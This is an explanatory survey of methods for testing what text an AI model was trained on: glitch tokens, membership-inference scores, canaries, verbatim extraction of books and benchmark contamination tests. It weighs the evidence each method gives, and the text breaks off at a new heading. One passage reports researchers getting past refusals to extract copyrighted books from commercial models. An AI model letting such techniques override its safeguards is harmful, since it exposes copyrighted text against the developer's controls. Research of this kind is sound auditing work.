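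A correct answer is unusually strong evidence that the token was in GPT-5's training data. A model can normally translate a phrase it has never seen by combining the meanings of its parts, but here GPT-5 receives only a single number. The Chinese phrase for "watch explicit videos free", for example, is token 162,657. Nothing about that number indicates Chinese text or videos, so the model can only have learned the connection in training. The investigator needs to check that the tokenizer turns the phrase into one token in that prompt, because a different split would give the model parts to work with.

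The test also uses gpt-oss only to find candidate tokens and takes its evidence from GPT-5's own answers, so it does not assume that the two models had the same training data. That assumption is the main weakness of using an open model to study a closed one. Applying the gpt-oss results directly to GPT-5 would have been a mistake, because GPT-5 was right all four times on each of five tokens that the larger gpt-oss model got wrong all four times.

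Claude's answers show that the questions were fair, but not how often GPT-5 would correctly guess the meaning of a token absent from its training data, so the size of the remaining error is unknown. Because so many of the long Chinese tokens concern gambling or pornography, a vague guess about either could sometimes look right. Testing tokens known to be absent from the training data would measure this error, but nobody outside OpenAI has a list of such tokens for GPT-5. Four consistent, specific translations are unlikely to be luck and are much stronger evidence than one correct answer out of four.

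Wrong answers are harder to interpret. If Zhang and colleagues are right about spam lists, a phrase could have appeared many times in GPT-5's training data without the model learning what it means. The tokens it didn't recognize may therefore have been in the data, though the researcher considered this unlikely.

The test also can't identify where the model saw a phrase. The recognized phrases had more search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some of the hits were spam, and others were lists of phrases for content filters to block. The number of hits had a rank correlation of 0.448 with the number of correct answers across the tokens. The researcher cautioned that this did not prove GitHub was the source, since phrases with many hits there may simply be common across the internet. The headline finding, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on "phrases from adult websites", is accurate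 about the phrases but doesn't show whether the websites were in the data, because a developer could remove every adult page and still train on a block list that contains the same words.

The method is also limited to strings that happen to be single tokens. It cannot test for a newspaper article or a book.

### What high norms say about the order of training

The English tokens with the highest norms in gpt-oss included "accordingly", "code", "Moreover" and "thereby". These words are common in reasoning, particularly about code. The researcher suggested that the last stage of training might have been reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Words used in that stage would have kept receiving updates, while weight decay slightly shrank the rest. The researcher also suggested that training might instead make especially large updates to reasoning words, whatever the order of the stages.

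The first explanation does not easily account for the Chinese tokens. Several gambling and adult phrases had norms above 200, not far below the 247 of "accordingly", but they seem unlikely to have appeared often in a final stage of coding practice.

Results from other models also give reason to doubt that norms reliably indicate token frequency. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong et al., 2026) compared norms with estimated token frequencies in four open models. In three of them, norms rose with frequency up to a point and then fell for the most common tokens. The turning point differed even between two models with the same vocabulary. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in the output weights of a small OLMo model. Low norms were a more dependable sign that a token was untrained. In all four models in the first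 paper, the 13 byte values that cannot occur in valid text had norms far below those of the trained tokens.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues also note that the final weights combine the effects of pretraining and post-training, which cannot be separated afterward. Testing the conjecture would require comparing gpt-oss with a copy saved before reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has released only the finished models.

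## Testing whether a given text was in the training data

A glitch token can reveal whether a model was trained on one unusual string, but authors and evaluators usually want to know about an article, a chapter or a test question. Membership inference works on any kind of text, because training on a text usually raises the probability the model assigns to it.

### Scores from token probabilities

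With gray-box access, an investigator can see the probability the model gives each token of a text, given the tokens before it. The simplest score is the average log-likelihood. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

average log-likelihood = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a high score is close to zero. Many papers use the loss instead, which is the same number without the minus sign.

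Loss alone is an unreliable sign that a model trained on a text, because some texts are easier to predict than others. Almost any model has low loss on a standard copyright notice, and a model may have high loss on an odd poem even if it trained on it. Researchers have tried to correct for this by comparing the loss on a text with how much a compression program can shrink it, or with the loss on slightly reworded copies.

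Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks only at the least likely tokens:

Min-K% = average of log *p* over the *K*% of tokens with the lowest *p*

Min-K% is based on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model rates as very unlikely, while training on the text would have made even those words more likely. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of one text probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01, and gives every token of another text 0.32. The average log-likelihoods are nearly the same, at −1.15 and −1.14. With *K* set to 20, only the least likely of the five tokens counts, so the scores are −4.6 and −1.1, and Min-K% rates the second text as more likely to have been in the training data.

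### Reference models and the limits of the best test

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how predictable a text is without training. The investigator trains many reference models, half of them with the text and half without, and records each one's loss on it. A normal curve fitted to each group gives the range of losses to expect in each case. The score compares the heights of the two curves at the loss of the model under investigation:

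LiRA score = *p*(loss, if trained with the text) ÷ *p*(loss, if trained without it)

Suppose the loss on the text averages 2.8 for models trained with it and 3.0 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, and the target model's loss is 2.85. The score is about 2.7. If the investigator started with a 10% probability that the text was in the training data, this result would raise it to about 23%.

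No outsider can afford to run LiRA on a commercial model, but it indicates how well cheaper tests could do under ideal conditions. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They drew each training set at random from a larger pool of web pages, so members and non-members did not differ systematically.

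Even with 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained once on each text with an amount of data typical for its size. The best result was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model reached only 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts with the highest scores on one model and found that 713 were members and 287 were false positives. Random selection would have produced about 500 false positives, because half of the pool were members.

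Repeating the training data made the test more accurate. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, the AUC was 0.797 after ten passes through its data. Longer texts were easier to detect, as were texts that came late in training, so a negative result may only mean that the text came early. The test was also more accurate on larger models when the amount of data stayed the same, and commercial models are far larger than these. The limit of 0.7 may therefore not hold for them, particularly for text that appears many times in their training data.

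### Estimating the probabilities from text alone

Many commercial products return only text, so the investigator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. In January 2026 Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, described a method called SimMIA, which works through a text one word at a time:

1. Give the model the text up to a certain point, with an instruction to return only the next word.
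2. Repeat the request, ten times for commercial models, and compare the answers with the real next word.
3. Score each answer by how close its meaning is to the real word's, as measured by a separate program.
4. Do the same again with a prefix, a series of other texts that the model has not trained on, placed in front.

An earlier method asked for long continuations, which drift away from the original as the model builds on its own words. Asking for a single word avoids this. The final score compares the results with and without the prefix:

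SimMIA score = −average over all words of (closeness with the prefix ÷ closeness without it)

Yi and Li observed that an unfamiliar prefix disrupts a model's predictions more for texts it trained on than for other texts. Training texts therefore have lower ratios and higher scores.

WPMIA, which Niu and colleagues published in September 2026, turns the sampled words into an estimate of the log-likelihood. Each answer counts toward the real word according to

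weight = exp((similarity − 1) ÷ τ)

where similarity is 1 for the same word and near 0 for an unrelated one, and τ controls how much credit near misses receive. With τ at 0.1, the value for commercial models, an exact match counts as 1 and a word with a similarity of 0.8 counts as 0.14. If three of ten answers match exactly, two have a similarity of 0.8 and the rest are unrelated, the estimate is about 0.33. Exact matching would give zero to any word that happened not to come up in ten tries, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. (The estimate is not a true probability, because one answer can count toward several similar words.)

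Niu and colleagues average the logarithms of these estimates across the text. They do this without a prefix, with a prefix of seven non-members, and with a prefix of seven members:

WPMIA score = (LL with non-member prefix − LL with member prefix) ÷ LL without prefix

If the three averages for a text are −2.6, −2.1 and −2.0, its score is 0.25. A text with averages of −2.3, −2.2 and −2.2 scores only about 0.05, because the choice of prefix hardly changes its averages.

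Testing 240 short texts took about 237,000 requests per model and cost from $78 for Gemini-2.5-Flash to $267 for GPT-5-Chat. The table shows the results, along with the AUC reported in SimMIA's own paper and the AUC Niu and colleagues measured for it.

| Model | WPMIA: members caught at 5% false positives | WPMIA: AUC | SimMIA: AUC, Yi and Li | SimMIA: AUC, Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
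| GPT-5-Chat | 67.3% | 0.910 | 0.757 | 0.833 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.5% | 0.782 | 0.754 | 0.741 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.1% | 0.663 | 0.867 | 0.605 |
| Average | 42.0% | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.726 |

The two SimMIA columns are a reason for caution because the AUC on Claude Haiku 4.5 is 0.867 in one and 0.605 in the other, even though both teams took ten samples per word and used a test set of the same size. WPMIA is also not the best test on every model. Niu and colleagues found that a version of SimMIA that counts only exact matches caught 73.3% of members on GPT-5-Chat.

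The result for GPT-5-Chat is surprisingly good because a test that uses ten sampled words at a time did much better than LiRA, which had the real probabilities and 128 reference models. GPT-5-Chat is a far larger model and may have memorized more, but the result could also come from how Yi and Li chose the test texts.

### Whether the scores measure membership or age

Yi and Li built the test set, WikiMIA-25, because older ones were outdated. By the time companies retire the models that fit a test set, their newer models may have trained on its "non-members". WikiMIA-25 consists of short Wikipedia passages about events, with members covering January 2015 to December 2016 and non-members covering March to September 2025.

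A score could separate these two groups without detecting membership. A model that never trained on a particular 2015 article would still have learned about the event it describes from news reports, so it would predict the article's names and places better than those of an event that happened after training ended.

The prefixes may add to the problem, because they come from the same two groups. After seven passages about 2025, a model is likely to predict another one, so the dates in a 2015 article become less probable, whereas seven passages about 2015 and 2016 make them more probable. The WPMIA score is high when the first prefix lowers the article's probability and the second raises it, so a 2015 article could score high even if it was never in the training data.

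This argument rests on the design of the test set and does not prove that the published scores come from dates. A simple control would be to compare events from two different periods, both after the model's training ended. Neither group could contain members, so an AUC well above 0.5 would have to come from something other than membership. Neither paper reports this control.

Yi and Li ran the closest thing to a control on WikiMIA, an earlier test set with a similar gap in dates. They replaced the usual prefix with ordinary Wikipedia passages that the model had not trained on, and the AUC fell from 0.70–0.75 to about 0.50. They concluded that the prefix should come from the same subject area as the texts under test. But the new prefix also lacked the recent dates of the old one, which could explain the drop equally well.

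The WPMIA results on WikiMIA are similarly ambiguous. On Pythia, an open model, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62 without prefixes and about 0.85 with both prefixes. It fell to 0.49 when six of the 14 prefix passages had the wrong label. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method needs a real contrast between members and non-members. But swapping the labels also mixes old passages with new ones, which would lower the AUC if the method were distinguishing passages by date.

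### Classifiers that never query the model

A direct way to check a test set is to try to sort its texts into members and non-members without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) did this for eight published test sets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. On WikiMIA, a crude rule that calls a text a member if the latest date in it is before 2023 caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published test that queried a model. A classifier trained on word counts caught 94.7% at the same rate.

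| Test set | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg (older books) | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, all dates against one month | Members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, two neighboring months | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

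Differences between members and non-members are often hard to anticipate. The Project Gutenberg set matched the two groups by publication year, but the website had since changed the standard text it adds to each book, including the file extension in a link. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to mention "GPT-4" as those from February.

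Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, independently found the same problem in six datasets. Their word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, where years such as "2014" and "2023" were among the most useful words. Its lowest AUC was 0.60, on paper abstracts that seldom contain dates.

If a blind classifier succeeds on a test set, a membership test's good score on that set is weak evidence that it detects membership. The classifier's success does not prove that the membership test used the same clues, and the classifier learns from labeled examples, which a membership test may not have. The blind classifiers predate WikiMIA-25, and neither of the 2026 papers reports one for it. WikiMIA-25 has a gap of more than eight years between members and non-members, wider than the six-year gap in WikiMIA.

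SimMIA and WPMIA also did well on MIMIR, a test set with no gap in dates between members and non-members. MIMIR comes from the Pile, whose creators randomly set aside some texts before anyone trained on the rest. But the version both papers used leaves out any non-member that shares more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data. The remaining non-members are unusual texts, and Meeus and colleagues found that word counts alone could often identify them. The table compares the AUCs from word counts with those of WPMIA on the largest Pythia model WPMIA was tested on.

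| Source of the texts | WPMIA | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.953 | 0.799 |
| Computer code | 0.882 | 0.860 |
| Research papers (arXiv) | 0.753 | 0.730 |
| Medical papers | 0.742 | 0.783 |
| Wikipedia | 0.655 | 0.580 |
| General web pages | 0.569 | 0.539 |

WPMIA and word counts did well on the same sources and poorly on the others. WPMIA did better than word counts on five of the six sources, so it may detect some membership, but most of its success could come from the unusual non-members.

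When Meeus and colleagues used a milder filter that kept members and non-members similar, eleven earlier tests had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54 on Pythia. These included Min-K% and a test that needed only generated text. Part of the difficulty is that members and non-members from the Pile share many passages, so some non-members were partly in the training data. Removing the overlap makes the groups different again, and there is no agreed way to avoid this.

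WPMIA's false positive rate of 5% applies to texts from 2025. Niu and colleagues did not measure how often it flags 2015 articles that were absent from the training data. If the score mainly reflected age, it would flag such articles as often as it flags members, about 42% of the time. A flag would then leave a 10% prior probability of membership unchanged, instead of raising it to the 48% calculated in the first section.

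### Why good comparison texts are hard to find

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better test sets would not solve the problem for commercial models. Outsiders cannot retrain the model, so they need comparison texts that were not in the training data but could just as easily have been, and each kind they might use has a flaw.

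Texts published after the model's training ended are certain to be non-members, but they differ from older texts in ways that blind classifiers exploit. Niu and colleagues still suggest using them as non-member prefixes in outside audits, with older public texts standing in for members. That would build the difference in dates into the test.

An investigator can reduce date-related differences between the texts by comparing those from just before and just after the training cutoff. Meeus and colleagues tried this with research papers and OpenLLaMA, an open model whose training data ended in February 2023. Word counts could barely distinguish February papers from March papers (AUC 0.534), and the membership tests also did little better than chance.

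The method only works for texts from around the cutoff, and it assumes that the developer was still collecting that kind of text at the time. If OpenLLaMA's developers had downloaded the papers a year earlier, none of the February papers would have been members. A commercial model's announced cutoff may also be inexact. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data can include some text from after the official date.

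Unpublished drafts seem to be better comparison texts. If a newspaper has several drafts of an article and the model gives the published version a much higher probability than the drafts, that seems to be evidence that the model was trained on the published version. Some methods of dataset inference, which test a whole collection of texts at once, rely on comparisons like this. But a published version is usually more polished than its drafts, which could make it more probable even under a model that wasn't trained on it.

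Publishing a text also leads other people to write about it online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the books would still give the published text a higher probability than the same text about Leo Osborne, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter. An investigator who compared the two versions would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the books, even though the alternative was a fair one.

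Zhang and colleagues argue against using membership tests as proof that a text was in the training data. They accept the tests in laboratory experiments, where researchers control the training data, and for narrowing a long list of candidates that someone will then check in another way. A publisher could reasonably use WPMIA to decide which articles to investigate, but not to show a court that a developer had trained a model on them.

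### Planting canaries before publication

Canaries avoid the problem because the publisher creates the comparison texts in advance and keeps them private. A planted string that ranks first among 1,000 equally likely candidates gives a p-value of 0.001, if the choice was random and had no effect on other texts. A meaningless string hidden in the code of a web page meets the second condition fairly well, since hardly anyone will read or quote it. The publisher should also record the list of candidates and the draw before release, as evidence that it didn't choose the string afterward.

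Ranking limits false accusations, but the test can still miss text that was in the training data. Meeus and colleagues examined made-up passages that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. The most successful test compared the model's loss with Llama 2's. Its AUC was 0.542 when a passage appeared 10 times, 0.617 at 100 times and 0.704 at 1,000 times. A publisher would have to repeat such a passage many times to detect it reliably in one document, and a developer who removes repeated text might delete it.

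A publisher with many documents can combine canaries that are too weak to give convincing evidence individually. An AUC of 0.542 means that a canary beats a random alternative 54.2% of the time. Suppose a publisher plants a different canary in each of 1,000 articles and they perform equally well. If the model had trained on none of the articles, the canaries would on average beat 50% of their alternatives, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. An average of 54.2% would then have a p-value of roughly two in a million.

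Ranking canaries also requires token probabilities, which many commercial products do not provide. Sampling the model's outputs instead works poorly when the canaries are random strings. If training raised a string's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, an investigator would still need about a million samples to see it once.

Watermarking can make it possible to detect training on a text from the model's output alone. The publisher writes or rewrites its text with a program that slightly favors words from a secret, randomly chosen list. A model trained on enough of this text also uses those words more often, and the investigator can calculate how likely the increase would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues report that this can work when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. But 5% of a 10-trillion-token collection is 500 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper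 has published, so the method is better suited to smaller sets of fine-tuning data.

For documents that are already public, the only method Zhang and colleagues consider sound is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Canaries and watermarks don't help with these documents.

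## Getting a model to reproduce text it was trained on

A membership score is only as reliable as its comparison texts. When a model reproduces a long passage word for word, the comparison can be much less careful, because such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Why a long match is strong evidence

Suppose a model has never seen a passage, but predicts English so well that it gives each correct token a probability of 0.38. The chance that it writes 50 tokens, or about 37 words, exactly as in the original is

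0.38⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻²¹

An investigator who tried this a million times on each of a thousand passages would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting even one match by luck. If the estimate were too low by a factor of a million, the chance would still be one in a million, a margin for error that membership tests lack.

The figure of 0.38 is deliberately generous. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was to write each 50-token stretch of four books published after its training ended. After excluding quotations from older works, it found that the likeliest stretch had a probability of at most about 10⁻²¹, equivalent to 0.38 per token. A newer model may predict unseen prose better. Formulaic text is an exception, because if each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token match happens by chance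 about once in 200 tries.

Short matches are much weaker evidence than long ones that a passage was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the others, so luck could account for roughly a quarter of the matches on training passages. When the match had to be 50 tokens long, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and one of the others, which turned out to have been in the training data.

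A long match is also not evidence that a model was trained on a text if the prompt supplied that text. Asking the model to repeat a sentence is an obvious case. A less obvious one is using an automatic search to find a short prompt that makes the model produce a chosen quotation. Cooper and colleagues used such a search to get Llama 2 to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

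### Continuing a text, filling gaps and choosing the original

Models can recite only a small part of their training data at this length, so researchers have looked for weaker signs of recall. But these signs again require carefully chosen comparison texts.

One approach is to give the model the first half of a text and compare its continuation with the real second half. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, sample 50 or 100 continuations and score each by its overlap with the original:

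coverage = words of the real ending inside matching runs of at least *L* words ÷ all words of the real ending

The test had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o when distinguishing Wikipedia articles from before 2017 from those from after March 2024. The AUCs fell to 0.57 and 0.55 for old and recently edited versions of the same articles. Differences in date or subject may therefore explain much of the first result. The second comparison can understate how well the test works, because a model that memorized the old version can also recite whatever the new one kept.

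Masking tests whether a model can recall single words. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, used BERT, a small language model, to find words with high surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context). They hid these words one at a time and asked the model under investigation to fill them in. If it recovered at least two, they flagged the passage.

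One test masks words in a passage and checks whether the model can fill them in. On about 8,000 passages from books, half of them presumed to be in GPT-4's training data ("members"), 82% to 83% of the passages the test flagged were members, compared with 57% for a continuation test. When the masked words were chosen by their rank among BERT's guesses, the test caught 64% of members, which implies a false positive rate of about 13%. At those rates, if only one in ten passages had been members, about 35% of the flags would have been correct. The non-members all came from books published in 2023, while the members came from older, popular books that people discuss widely online. One masked word was "Silmarils", in a passage that also mentions Morgoth, and a model could fill that gap from an encyclopedia article about Tolkien.

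In a multiple-choice test, the model picks the original wording from several options instead of writing it out. In *Evidencing Unauthorized Training Data from AI Generated Content using Information Isotopes*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) hide an expression and offer the original alongside alternatives with the same meaning, which they call information isotopes. They tested six commercial models on 600 news articles. On average, the models picked the original noun 76.1% of the time in articles from 2022, which the researchers treated as training data, and 54.5% of the time in articles from 2024.

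The reported accuracy of 99% applies to batches of about 40 passages. For a single passage of up to 256 words, the accuracy on GPT-3.5 was 68.4%. Averaging 40 scores reduces random variation by a factor of √40, or about 6.3, which is enough to raise 68% to more than 99% if the scores follow a normal curve. Averaging also makes any other consistent difference between two groups easier to detect, including one unrelated to training.

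The GPT-3.5 result probably reflects something other than training. Hallinan and colleagues give August 2021 as the training cutoff for all the GPT-3.5 models they used. If the version Qi and colleagues tested had the same cutoff, it was trained on neither the 2022 articles nor the 2024 ones, yet the isotope test still distinguished the two sets. This comparison is in effect the control for dates that SimMIA and WPMIA lacked, and the isotope test seems to fail it, unless OpenAI added later text to the model.

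In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) applied another multiple-choice test, DE-COP, to books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher. The model must tell the original paragraph from three machine-written paraphrases. On paywalled text, GPT-4o's scores separated books published before its training cutoff from later ones with an AUC of 0.82, which suggests OpenAI may have trained it on this text without a license.

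The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, largely because only five of the 24 books came out after the cutoff. GPT-4o also picked the original 78% of the time for those five books, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so it can usually recognize human prose without having seen it. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that excerpts could have reached OpenAI through quotations on the web or in users' messages. They also disclose that one of them, Tim O'Reilly, runs the publisher.

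### Recovering whole books from commercial models

Recitation of long passages avoids most of these problems. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a repetitive prompt, unrelated to any document, to make ChatGPT write out training text. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of likely training data. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered far more text. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for an exact continuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers used a known technique for getting around refusals. The researchers then repeatedly asked each model to continue, without giving it any more of the book. They counted only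 nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
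| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts, across 13 books, recovered 10% or less. The results can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because the settings differed between models and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter.

A 100-word passage is about 133 tokens long, so the earlier calculation gives a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. Allowing small differences from the original raises the probability, but not enough to make luck plausible. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training had ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening. Knowing a book's plot does not produce such matches either. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the right characters and events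 but no matching passage long enough to count.

### A disputed claim about fine-tuned models

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into the full text of novels. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 other books and sampled 100 answers to each summary. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

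In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the headline percentage. Cooper also worked on the two studies of memorization and book extraction above. She wrote the critique after people considering lawsuits asked about using the paper as evidence.

The main objection to the coverage measure is that it counts a word as reproduced if it falls in a matching run of as few as five words. For each book, the researchers searched for such runs in generated text about 100 times the book's length. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, they reported coverage of 20% to 51% even though no answer matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

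The prompts may also have supplied some of the wording. Each summary was about half as long as the excerpt, kept its sentence order and included characters' names. Liu and colleagues did not count any five-word run that also appeared in the summary, but a model could still combine scattered words from the summary into a new run that happens to match the book.

A revised version of the paper answers some of this, reporting that coverage averaged 48.5% for books by authors the models had not been fine-tuned on. Runs of more than 50 words made up only 5.6% of that coverage, or roughly 3% of the average book's text. This share varies widely between books, however, and with GPT-4o such runs covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

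Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage chance could produce. They compared each book with answers written for unrelated books and got an average of 11.1%. This estimate is probably too low because the prompts for those answers contained none of the tested book's names or events. Cooper recommends running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would include the effect of the summaries. A related experiment suggests that this effect could be large, since GPT-4o fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead of real books still reached 19.4% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale*, with no matching run longer than 18 words.

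The paper is therefore good evidence that these models memorized long passages from some of the books, but it does not establish that they memorized 85–90% of any book.

### Which copy the model learned from

A recited passage shows that the text was in the training data, but not where the developer got it. Cooper and colleagues encountered this problem when choosing books that Llama could not have seen. One of them, a 2025 prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A model that completed those lines would have learned them from the poem itself or from one of the many pages that quote it.

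Liu and colleagues tried to rule out that their models had learned book passages from web pages. They searched two collections of web pages, each with roughly 4 trillion tokens, for the longest passages the models had produced. About 90% of those longer than 150 words were missing, which they took as a sign that the developers had trained on complete books. But only about 13% were missing when they ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, so the models could have learned most of the long passages from the web. The models also tended to reproduce more of books with more Goodreads ratings, as they would if popular books appear in more places online.

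The researchers also note that 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, two pirated collections. This is weak evidence that the developers used either collection, since both contain so many well-known books that a similar list would probably overlap with them whatever the developers had used.

Recovering nearly all of a book in order is better evidence that the training data included a complete copy, because scattered quotations seldom add up to a whole novel. It still does not show which copy was used. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, so even if Claude reproduced a book perfectly, that would not show that the company had used a pirated copy.

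### Why failure to recall proves little

Ahmed and colleagues could not get any of the four models to continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3. The result looked the same as for the novel published after the models were trained, so it is almost no evidence of whether the developers used *The Duchess War*.

Post-training can suppress a model's recitation of text without removing its memory of it. The *New York Times* submitted 100 articles as evidence that GPT-4 had memorized its work. Ravichander and colleagues found that by May 2024 the model no longer reproduced them exactly, and they suspect further post-training or output filters. Liu and colleagues could observe the effect directly in Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from before and after post-training. By their five-word measure, coverage was as high as 92% before post-training and between 10.5% and 24.5% after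 it. Fine-tuning on Murakami's work brought it back to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The measure exaggerates memorization, but a fall and recovery of this size is hard to explain unless the text was still in the weights.

Developers also commonly remove duplicate documents before training, which makes recitation less likely even though the model still trains on the text.

An investigator may never get a model to output a passage it has memorized. Cooper and colleagues calculated that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was more probable under Llama 3.1 70B than anything in a comparison book by the same author, but only 12.3% had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. For *Killer Instinct*, another book in Llama's training data, only one 50-token stretch exceeded the threshold set by its comparison book, so even an investigator with full access to the weights would have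 found almost no sign that Meta had used it.

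## Testing whether a model was trained on a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. If a model's training data contained the questions or their answers, its score may reflect memory as well as ability, a problem known as contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. An examiner cannot tell them apart from their scores alone. Contamination can affect release decisions as well as rankings, because companies such as OpenAI use benchmark scores to help judge whether a model is safe to release.

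Keeping the questions secret solves only part of the problem. A model may have trained on the published case report that a medical question was based on, or on news that revealed the answer to a forecasting question. It may also have practiced on so many similar problems that a new one no longer tests reasoning, or it may find the answer online during the test. Angulo and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot rule out contamination in a closed model, so anyone reporting its score should often list contamination as "unknown". The tests described below mostly check for training on the benchmark's own questions and answers.

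### Whether the model prefers the published order

Many benchmarks are public files that list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. The investigator measures the probability the model gives to the whole file, shuffles the questions *m* times, and measures the probability of each shuffled version:

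p-value = (number of shuffled versions more probable than the published one + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1)

If the model assigns none of 99 shuffled versions of the benchmark a higher probability than the published version, the p-value is 0.01. The shuffled versions contain the same words as the original, so differences in date or subject cannot cause a false alarm.

This p-value cannot be lower than 1 ÷ (*m* + 1), so getting strong evidence requires a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divided the benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighboring questions. For each block, they subtracted the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order. They then used a t-test, which compares an average with its random variation, to check whether the differences were reliably above zero.

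They tried both versions on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks of around 1,000 questions each. The tests detected every benchmark that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. With the block method, one p-value was about 2 in 100 billion. They found little sign of widespread contamination in four public models.

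Despite the paper's title, the test needs gray-box access, because the investigator has to see the probability the model assigns to a long, fixed text. The published order of the questions must also be arbitrary. If the benchmark's creators grouped the questions by topic, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark might also assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. Oren and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling their benchmarks before training on them, but an investigator can't do that with a benchmark that is already public. The test will also miss a model that trained on the questions in a different order or one at a time from separate web pages.

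### Pooling weak signals from many texts

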